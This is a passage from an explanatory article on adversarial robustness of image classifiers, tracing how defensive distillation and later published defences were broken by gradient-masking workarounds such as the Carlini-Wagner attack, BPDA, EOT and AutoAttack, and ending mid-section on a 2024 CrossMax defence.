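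Papernot and colleagues noted that other attacks might still work. But they wrote that the defence wouldn't start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be close to optimal against any model. They also argued that it was unclear how knowing about the distillation would help an attacker.

### How the gradient rounds to zero

Suppose an ordinary network's logits for an image are 2 and 0, which give the first class a probability of 88%. Training at T = 100 divides the logits by 100 before they are converted to probabilities, so a network must learn logits about a hundred times larger, such as 200 and 0, to give the same 88%. When T returns to 1, the logits still differ by 200, and the less likely class gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷.

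Papernot and colleagues ran their networks in 32-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer therefore stores one probability as exactly 1 and the others as exactly 0. In the formula for the derivative, every term that could be non-zero contains the product of two different classes' probabilities, and these products are now all zero. The computed derivative is therefore zero for every pixel, however strongly the logits respond to the image.

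The argument for smoothness relied on the logits staying fixed as T increased, but training makes them grow with T. Carlini and Wagner, whose attacks are described below, summed the absolute values of the logits for each image. The sum averaged 5.8 in an undistilled network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

The effect was already visible in the original results. For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient of the network distilled at T = 100 was below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with only 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of smoothing. But 10⁻⁴⁰ is so close to the bottom of the 32-bit range that rounding is a more likely explanation. (In 64-bit arithmetic, 10⁻⁸⁷ would be tiny but not zero, so the protection depended partly on the number format.)

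Returning T to 1 cannot remove any adversarial examples. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest, so the distilled network assigns every image to the same class at T = 1 as at T = 100. The change in T only masks the gradients, so any real robustness would have to come from the training. Measuring that robustness required an attack that didn't depend on the softmax.

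### Getting the gradient back

*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, July 2016) presented the first such attack, eight months after the defence appeared. A white-box attacker can read the logits, so Carlini and Wagner divided them by T before applying the softmax, which made the gradients usable again. They also slightly simplified how JSMA chooses pixels. Against an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the modified attack made the network assign 96.4% of images to the attacker's chosen class and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

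The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network and needed to change more pixels. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this comparison wasn't entirely fair, because they had designed their changes for distilled networks.

Running JSMA on the logits would not have worked. JSMA gives all logit changes equal weight, although raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the network's answer. Distillation magnifies both relevant and irrelevant changes, and the irrelevant ones can lead the attack to reject useful pixels.

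### The Carlini-Wagner attack

A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced a more general attack. Like Szegedy and colleagues' attack, it searches for the smallest change δ that makes the network classify an image x as a chosen class t, while keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The condition on the class is hard for an optimiser to handle, because the answer jumps from one class to another and gives no indication of how close the image is to the boundary. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a margin loss on the logits, written here as Z:

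f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), 0 )

The inner difference is how far the target's logit falls short of the highest logit among the other classes. The loss reaches zero when the target catches up. The attack then minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times this loss:

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

They chose f after testing seven candidates on an undefended MNIST network with randomly chosen target classes. The attack succeeded in 100% of cases when they computed the margin from logits, but in only 44% when they computed the same margin from probabilities. So the softmax can obstruct an attack even on an undefended network.

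In their explanation, the target's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start and steep near the end. For one probability-based loss, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is then about a million times too large near the end, so the optimiser ignores the size of the perturbation there. With logits, the slope stays roughly constant, so a single value of c works throughout.

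To keep the pixels valid, they introduced a new variable w for each input value and set

x + δ = ½ · (tanh(w) + 1)

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can change w freely. Clipping is simpler, but clipping the image after every step disrupts optimisers that carry momentum between steps, and clipping inside the loss creates flat regions where the search can get stuck.

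The best c was usually the smallest one for which the attack succeeded. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but produced larger perturbations than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner compared the candidate losses, they chose c by binary search, with 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each. Finally, they rounded each pixel to a whole number from 0 to 255. If rounding spoiled the adversarial example, they adjusted pixels one at a time until it worked again.

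### Versions for three norms

The attack as described minimises the ℓ2 norm. Carlini and Wagner ran it from several random points near the original image to reduce the chance of stopping at a poor solution.

They also wanted to minimise the number of changed pixels, often called the ℓ0 norm, because Papernot and colleagues had measured robustness that way. This count has no useful gradient, so they applied the ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they estimated how much each pixel's change had lowered the loss, and froze the least useful pixel at its original value. They stopped when the ℓ2 attack failed using only the remaining pixels. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds more.

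For the ℓ∞ norm, penalising the largest change directly works badly because the penalty affects only the pixel that changed most. The optimiser reduces that change while another grows, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every change larger than a threshold τ. They began with τ = 1 and multiplied it by 0.9 each time all the changes fell below it.

The ℓ∞ attack could make an undefended Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each colour value. None of the attacks took more than a few minutes per image.

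### How distilled networks compared with ordinary ones

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the 2015 paper and distilled them at T = 100. Their versions of the older attacks all failed on the distilled networks. Their three new attacks succeeded every time on both distilled and undistilled networks. The table gives the average perturbation size for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

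| Measure | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 norm | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ norm | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

For the easiest target class on MNIST, the attack needed to change an average of 10 pixels, or 1.3% of the image, to fool the distilled network. Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to estimate about 14%. Their estimate was too high by a factor of ten because it measured only the changes JSMA could find.

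Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations needed to fool the network nearly doubled. Distillation may have made that network somewhat more robust, though they compared only one network of each kind, so the difference could partly be chance. The gain was still far too small for a defence, because the average ℓ∞ perturbation was only 0.023, or about 6/255, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255.

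They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported. But the average perturbation that the ℓ2 attack needed was unrelated to temperature, with a correlation of −0.05, so higher temperatures did not make the network more robust.

### Other ways past the defence

An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Papernot and colleagues found that their substitute-model attack fooled a distilled network that had resisted direct attack.

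Carlini and Wagner made such transfer attacks more reliable by looking for adversarial examples that the first network misclassified with high confidence. They replaced the 0 in the margin loss with −κ, so the optimiser keeps going until the target's logit exceeds every other by κ. They tested this on two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data. The share of examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required κ = 40 to reach 100%. Carlini and Wagner recommended testing any defence with high-confidence transfer attacks, because they work even if the defence blocks gradients completely.

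*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted class. The attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that would restore the correct class. Brendel and colleagues showed that it also breaks defensive distillation, as one would expect, since changing the temperature never changes the predicted class.

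Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that even a simple one-step gradient attack like FGSM gets past distillation when it targets a particular wrong class. This follows from the softmax formula. Suppose the correct class y has a probability of 1 after rounding. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is then zero, which gives no direction to an attacker who only tries to raise that loss. But the gradient of the loss for a wrong class t is ∇z_y − ∇z_t, which generally isn't zero, because the tiny probability F_t cancels out when one differentiates its logarithm.

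This seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding that the older targeted attacks failed. The software may explain the difference, because a program that rounds F_t to zero before taking the logarithm still loses the gradient.

Katzir and Elovici argued much more broadly that blocking targeted attacks would require making the network unable to learn, because these attacks use the same gradients that train it. This follows only for defences that work by removing gradients. A network could have usable gradients and still classify every input in the perturbation set correctly. An attacker could then compute which way to change the input, but no allowed change would produce a wrong answer.

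### What Papernot and McDaniel revised

Also in July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation stopped FGSM as well as JSMA. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, FGSM fooled an ordinary network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. But their own ℓ∞ attack fooled a distilled network of the same design every time, and the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.18, well below the 0.3 used for FGSM.

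By February 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot had acknowledged that distillation "accidentally" masked gradients and that it did more to flatten the model than to make it classify more points correctly.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) then redesigned the method in *Extending Defensive Distillation*. They accepted that both transfer attacks and Carlini and Wagner's optimisation could evade the original. They replaced the high temperature with T = 1 throughout. The new method still passed information from one network to another, but that information was now how uncertain the first network was about each image.

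To measure this uncertainty, they ran the first network 20 times on each training image, switching off random neurons each time, and calculated how much the logits varied. They then gave the second network an extra "outlier" class. If σ is the variation for an image and σₘₐₓ is the largest variation in the training set, the new label assigns a probability of 0.9 · σ/σₘₐₓ to the outlier class and the rest to the correct class. The second network should therefore learn to label unfamiliar images, including adversarial ones, as outliers.

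On MNIST, the new defence reduced clean accuracy from 98.41% to 97.28% and classified fewer than 1% of clean images as outliers. It recovered the correct digit or flagged the image as an outlier for a large share of FGSM-style and JSMA examples whose perturbations had an ℓ2 norm below 4. Perturbations with a norm above 5 began to visibly change the digit. Transfer attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests that the new version was not just hiding its gradients. But Carlini and Wagner's attack still evaded the defence when κ was between 2 and 2.5, and a white-box attacker can choose κ. Papernot and McDaniel tested the defence only on MNIST and called their evaluation preliminary.

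## Studies that re-attacked many published defences

From 2017 onwards, a few researchers tested whether the failure of defensive distillation was an exception by attacking batches of published defences with full knowledge of how each one worked. Many of the defences lost nearly all their reported accuracy. On CIFAR-10, most of those that held up were forms of adversarial training, and even these misclassified roughly half of the attacked images.

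### Ten detectors of adversarial images

Papernot and McDaniel's redesigned distillation let a network label an image as an outlier instead of guessing its class. At about the same time, other researchers had a similar idea, that a network that can't classify adversarial images correctly might at least recognise and reject them. An attacker then has to find an image that fools the classifier and gets past the detector.

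Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked the ten detectors of adversarial examples proposed in the first seven papers on the subject. They considered three kinds of attacker. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know the detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and is therefore a white-box attacker. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but not its weights, and has to attack a copy trained on different data.

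Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors were much less effective than people had believed. One of them, a small network applied to the classifier's inner layers, recognised 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10. The best version Carlini and Wagner managed to train caught 81% of examples from their own 2016 attack, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector, a statistical test that compares whole sets of images, could not tell the complete CIFAR-10 test set from adversarial versions of its 10,000 images.

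For the white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner needed a single loss that covered both the classifier and the detector. They built a combined classifier G, which has the N ordinary classes and one extra class for "adversarial":

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for each ordinary class i
G(x)_N₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ for the extra class

Here Z(x) are the classifier's logits and D(x) is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. Suppose the highest logit is 10. If D is 0.2, the extra class scores 12 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 8, and G keeps the classifier's answer. Any image that G assigns to a wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, so the attacker can run the existing attack on G as a single network. Against a detector that was itself a neural network, the attack succeeded every time on MNIST, and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation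 rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The choice of loss made a large difference. One detector runs the network 30 times on the same image, switching off random neurons each time, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of the zero-knowledge attacks on CIFAR-10. When Carlini and Wagner built this variation into G, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial images. They traced the problem to the softmax, because the detector measures variation in the probabilities and not in the logits. They then removed the detector's score from the loss, fixed a set of random switch-off patterns, and searched for a change to the image that produced the same wrong answer under all of them. Because the detector rejects only images whose answers vary, this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

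This was the only detector of the ten that they did not consider completely broken. It raised the average perturbation an attack needed from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what people can see, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation was still imperceptible. A white-box attacker needed almost as large a perturbation as an attacker who didn't have the weights. They thought randomisation was the most promising direction for future work.

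A second detector, which measures how closely an image's inner-layer output resembles those of training images from the same class, was somewhat effective on MNIST, where evading it took an average perturbation of 3.81. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than the originals.

Some of the apparent success on MNIST arose because the dataset's makers centred smaller digits on a larger black square, which left pixels near the border almost always exactly zero. Adversarial perturbations usually change those pixels slightly. One detector relied on this difference, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10. They concluded that nobody had yet found an intrinsic property that separates adversarial images from ordinary ones.

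### Seven of nine defences at one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine papers accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference that argued for robustness to white-box attackers without offering a proof. They excluded two defences with proofs and one that claimed only to resist attackers without the weights. They included one method proposed for studying and detecting adversarial examples rather than as a defence.

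Seven of the nine defences relied on what the study called obfuscated gradients, which are gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design, unlike the masking a network can learn during one-step adversarial training. Obfuscated gradients take three forms, and the study offered attackers a way to overcome each.

Some defences cause **shattered gradients** because they contain an operation that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every value from 0.61 to 0.69. A tiny change in the image therefore usually leaves the encoding unchanged, and the gradient is zero.

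The remedy is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Backpropagation first runs the image forward through the network to get the output, then works backward through the layers to get the gradient. BPDA keeps the real operation on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function that resembles it on the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, the substitute is a set of ramps in place of steps. Many other defences only clean up the image before a normal classifier sees it, so their output is close to their input. For these, the attacker can pretend on the backward pass that the cleaning step does nothing at all. If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, this means

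∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the point g(x).

The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors mostly average out. When the substitute was also used on the forward pass, the attack worked much worse or not at all, because it was then run on a different network.

**Stochastic gradients.** Other defences make random choices each time they classify an image. One resized the image by a random amount and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one set of choices can point the wrong way for the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation, then

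∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))],

so the attacker computes the gradient under several random draws and averages the results before each step. Against a defence that randomly switched off neurons, ten draws per step were enough. The authors of the resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random choices and dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack had left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and EOT left none. This was so even though the study counted an attack as successful only if the defence got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

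**Vanishing and exploding gradients.** A third group of defences runs a long computation on each input, such as a search for the nearest "natural" image. Backpropagating through hundreds of steps makes the gradients shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The proposed way around this is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches over a different variable. Defense-GAN, for example, replaces each incoming image with the closest picture that its generator can produce. The generator is a network G that turns a list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. An attacker can search over z directly. The replacement step should leave each candidate G(z) unchanged because G can already produce it, so the attacker needs to differentiate through G only once.

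Reparameterisation, the third remedy, has the weakest record of the three. It produced adversarial digits that would have fooled a perfect version of Defense-GAN every time, with perturbations less than one and a half times the usual size. But the real Defense-GAN finds the closest picture only approximately, and its errors changed the adversarial digits enough to make them fail. BPDA did somewhat better, with a success rate of 45%. PixelDefend, the other defence in this group, was also broken with BPDA rather than reparameterisation.

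The table gives the accuracy that remained under the study's attacks, with each obfuscating defence used alone and not combined with adversarial training.

| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
| Five image transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
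| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 47% |

The two surviving defences were both forms of adversarial training. They survived only in the sense that the new attacks did not lower their reported accuracy. For cascade adversarial training, that accuracy was only 15%, even with a limit of 0.015, half that used for the other CIFAR-10 entries. PGD adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept over 70% at that limit and 47% at 0.031.

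Combining an obfuscating defence with adversarial training could make a network less robust than adversarial training alone. *Thermometer Encoding* had reported 80% accuracy for such a combination, and the study reproduced this figure with that paper's attack. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training on its own. As in one-step training, the network had learned to resist only the weak attack it was trained on.

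### Two more at CVPR 2018

Athalye and Carlini's short follow-up, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested the two white-box defences at that year's main computer-vision conference. Pixel Deflection replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then removes the noise. The High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser uses a neural network to clean the image. The attacks reduced both defences to 0% accuracy on ImageNet under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, stricter than the limits in the original papers.

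Breaking Pixel Deflection required BPDA, whereas standard PGD broke the denoiser when run through the denoiser and classifier together. Gu and Rigazio had found the same weakness in their own autoencoder in 2014. The tests described as white-box in the denoiser paper used only attackers who knew the classifier but were unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini objected that any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence, and that many earlier schemes already stopped attackers unaware of them.

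### The limits of a checklist for masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also listed five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without the weights do better than attacks with them.
- Attacks with no size limit fall short of 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger ε does not increase the success rate.

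Each of these signs would be impossible if the white-box attack were working properly. The original evaluation of thermometer encoding, for example, showed the second sign. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

The study warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat passing it as proof that a defence was genuine. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defence adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add during adversarial training. In its developers' tests, it showed none of the five signs.

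Popovic and colleagues trained a network with and without this noise on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255. Under ten-step PGD, the noise raised accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, so the noisy network was less robust than the plain one. The other versions of the noise they tried also did worse than the plain network under this attack.

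The checklist probably missed this because it mostly compares attacks with each other. If none of them averages over the noise, they can all be too weak and still give consistent results. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the tests but acknowledged that even this might not catch every case.

### Thirteen defences whose authors mostly knew better

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to break it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, and substantially lowered the reported robustness of all of them. Most of the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but at least three had not. The new attacks required no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the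 original papers. The original evaluations had missed these attacks because of a few kinds of mistake.

The most obvious mistake was stopping the attack too early. One defence trained several networks to disagree with one another as much as possible about the wrong classes. In the original evaluation, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4% under 10 steps of PGD with ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size alone reduced this to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%, but more steps made no further difference. Three random restarts reduced it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a misclassified image as the Boundary Attack does, reduced it to 0%. The original evaluation had included many attacks, but several were close variants of PGD and so tended to fail together.

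In other evaluations, the attack had targeted only part of the defence or had handled its randomness badly. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its original evaluation used BPDA but did not average over the deletions. With averaging, accuracy fell from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for a version with adversarial training. A similar network with adversarial training alone kept over 40%. Mixup inference blends the image with random other images and averages the answers. Its original evaluation ran several attacks and averaged the resulting perturbations, but each attack had failed, and an average of failed perturbations is unlikely to succeed. When Tramèr and colleagues backpropagated through the blending, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, almost the same as the 42.5% of the underlying network without the defence.

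Several defences disrupted the gradient in ways that their original evaluations had not fully tested. The k-winners-take-all network did this deliberately. Each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes in the image make the logits jump. The original evaluation used transfer attacks to check that the robustness was real. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, even though the network had also been adversarially trained.

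In another case, the masking was accidental. An ensemble based on error-correcting codes computed its outputs through a numerically unstable series of exponentials and logarithms. The original paper reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.5 and cited the fall in accuracy as ε increased as evidence of genuine robustness. The 40% figure can't be right, because with pixel values between 0 and 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can get more than 10% of CIFAR-10 right when all the images are identical. Removing the unstable steps and targeting each wrong class in turn, with several restarts, reduced accuracy at ε = 0.031 from 57% to under 5%.

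The subtlest mistakes were in the loss function. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class whose detector gave the highest score. The original evaluation attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising every detector's score equally also raises that score without changing the answer, so even a perfect optimiser could maximise this loss and fail. Attacking with a loss that compared the target class's score with the others' reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues had initially expected this defence to survive, because its designers "seemed to have done everything right".

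A detector called The Odds are Odd failed for a related reason. It adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation stop just past the boundary between classes, where a little noise changes the answer, while PGD goes as far as it can and produces unusually high confidence. The detector could recognise both, and the paper reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image of another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its logits, so the result was neither too fragile nor too confident. This alone reduced detection to 17%, and also averaging over the noise reduced it to zero.

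The new attacks did not reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that the original evaluations were inadequate, and they allowed that some of the ideas might help if implemented well. They found some evidence of this in ME-Net, where training on reconstructed images had made the underlying classifier slightly robust. Even without the random deletions, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. The original authors agreed that the new attacks worked in all but one case, where they did not reply.

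### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences. In the same year, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that an automatic test could still be effective. Its test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

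Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically to search widely at first and more finely later. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. At preset checkpoints, if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

The first version uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The second uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

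DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5. Very large logits therefore no longer hide the gradients, as they did in distilled networks. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

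The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, rather than the worst one within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image and uses the network's scores to choose which to keep, for up to 5,000 queries.

Three of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show that different attacks fail on different defences. The third defence replaces the usual training loss with one based on distances to fixed class centres.

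| Accuracy under | PGD adversarial training | k-winners-take-all | Class-centre loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 39.99% | 89.48% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 44.28% | 32.34% | 0.00% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 79.28% | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 20.44% | 35.82% |
| All four together | 44.04% | 18.50% | 0.00% |
| Original paper's figure | 47.04% | 52.4% | 31.4% |

An evaluator who used only cross-entropy to attack the network trained with the class-centre loss would have measured 89% accuracy, even though the network had no robustness. The gradient-free attack was the most effective against k-winners-take-all. The three gradient-based attacks on the adversarially trained network gave accuracies within half a point of each other, as expected if the gradients were informative.

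Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on networks from 35 papers. Among the 49 networks without random components, accuracy under attack was lower than reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 points. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. They also tested nine randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 draws, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points on seven of them.

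Nearly three quarters of the 49 networks lost less than 10 points under AutoAttack, and the median loss was about four. Most of the published results were therefore only slightly too high, but a smaller group of networks lost most or all of their claimed robustness. The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 used variations of adversarial training, and the best of them, which had extra training data, kept 59.5% accuracy. On MNIST, the most robust network had been trained for provable robustness. AutoAttack became the standard test for the later benchmark RobustBench.

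AutoAttack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. It left k-winners-take-all with 18.5% robust accuracy, while Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts left 8% on a smaller sample. The tailored attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to almost zero on another network with the same defence. On ME-Net, AutoAttack and the tailored attack did about equally well. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and tailored attacks later broke a 2024 defence that had passed it.

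### What a run of broken defences implies about the next one

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked failed, but the thirteen were not a random sample, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general. They chose defences that illustrated different ideas, took only one where they expected two to fail in the same way, and may have favoured defences that looked breakable. They reported every defence they initially selected, so they did not leave out any that withstood attack. Even in a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with up to a fifth of such defences being sound.

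The ICLR study is better evidence about how common the problem was, because it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria. However, its figure of seven in nine describes a single year, when few authors tried adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein had the largest sample, but they could test only what other researchers made available, and several did not reply or could not provide a model or code. It is unclear which way this biases the results, though authors who trusted their defence would presumably have been happy to share it. Some papers also contributed several of the 49 networks, so the networks are not all independent defences.

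The studies' results also cannot be added together, because the studies overlap. Four of the thirteen defences in the adaptive-attack study appear in Croce and Hein's sample, and the same few researchers carried out most of the earlier work. Many of the failures also had a common cause. The failure of seven defences that all obfuscate gradients is good evidence that an eighth such defence will fail, but much weaker evidence about a defence that leaves its gradients intact.

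The studies justify a strong presumption against a new defence when the only evidence for it is that it withstood its authors' own attacks. Reported robustness was too high in nearly every case, including in papers that expert conference reviewers had accepted and papers that followed published advice on evaluation. A defence that adds a random or non-differentiable step to an ordinary network deserves particular suspicion, because so many of that type have failed.

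But the studies can't show that defence is impossible. Each attack exploited a specific flaw, such as a missing average or an unstable logarithm, that the next defence may not have. The studies also provide little evidence about defences that come with a proof, which the ICLR study excluded.

Adversarial training is the main reason not to conclude from these failures that every defence fails. Researchers have attacked it more than any other defence, and Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still describe it as the most effective defence without a formal guarantee. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 47% accuracy under attack in the original paper and 44% under AutoAttack, a drop of only three points. The same network classifies 87% of unaltered images correctly, so the original result already showed that the defence was incomplete.

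## A 2024 defence that passed the standard test and failed tailored attacks

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training and lowers clean accuracy, so researchers have kept looking for alternatives. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, proposed a defence that seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack. Tailored attacks later removed most of its apparent robustness. The first published attack was also faulty, which one of the defence's own designers noticed.

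### Noisy copies of the image and a vote between layers

This network receives four copies of an image at once, each at a different resolution. Fort and Lakshminarayanan shrink each 32-pixel-square CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarge these copies back to full size, and stack them with the original to make one input with 12 colour channels instead of 3. They also add random noise to every copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour. The idea came from the human eye, which constantly makes tiny movements and so receives many slightly different views of an object.

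The defence also takes predictions from many layers of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attached a small linear classifier to each layer and trained it to predict the image's class. When they attacked only the network's final answer, for example to change it from "dog" to "car", most of the earlier layers still predicted "dog". Attacks on early layers had little effect on late ones. An attacker would therefore have to fool many layers at once. The experiments didn't test how difficult this is, because each attack targeted a single layer. A white-box attacker can include all the layers in one loss.

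If the network averaged the layers' logits, an attacker could push one layer's score for a wrong class so high that it outweighed all the others. A voting rule called CrossMax is meant to prevent this:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all its logits, so that its favourite class scores 0 and the others score less.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
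3. Give each class its k-th highest score across the layers (k = 3 in the released code), and choose the class with the highest result.

Suppose three layers each give logits for "cat" and "dog". The first gives 5 and 3, the second gives 4 and 1, and an attacker has made the third give 0 and 30. The averages are 3 for cat and 11.3 for dog, so the fooled layer decides the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit, which leaves 0 and −2, 0 and −3, and −30 and 0. Step 2 changes nothing here, because each class's highest score is already 0. With k = 2, each class gets its second-highest score, which is 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is still cat.

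In CrossMax, a class's score depends on whichever layer currently ranks k-th, and if the attacker raises that layer's score, another layer takes its place. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this switching to make attacks harder, and compared the rule to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. But the switching is also likely to mask the gradients.

### The claimed accuracies

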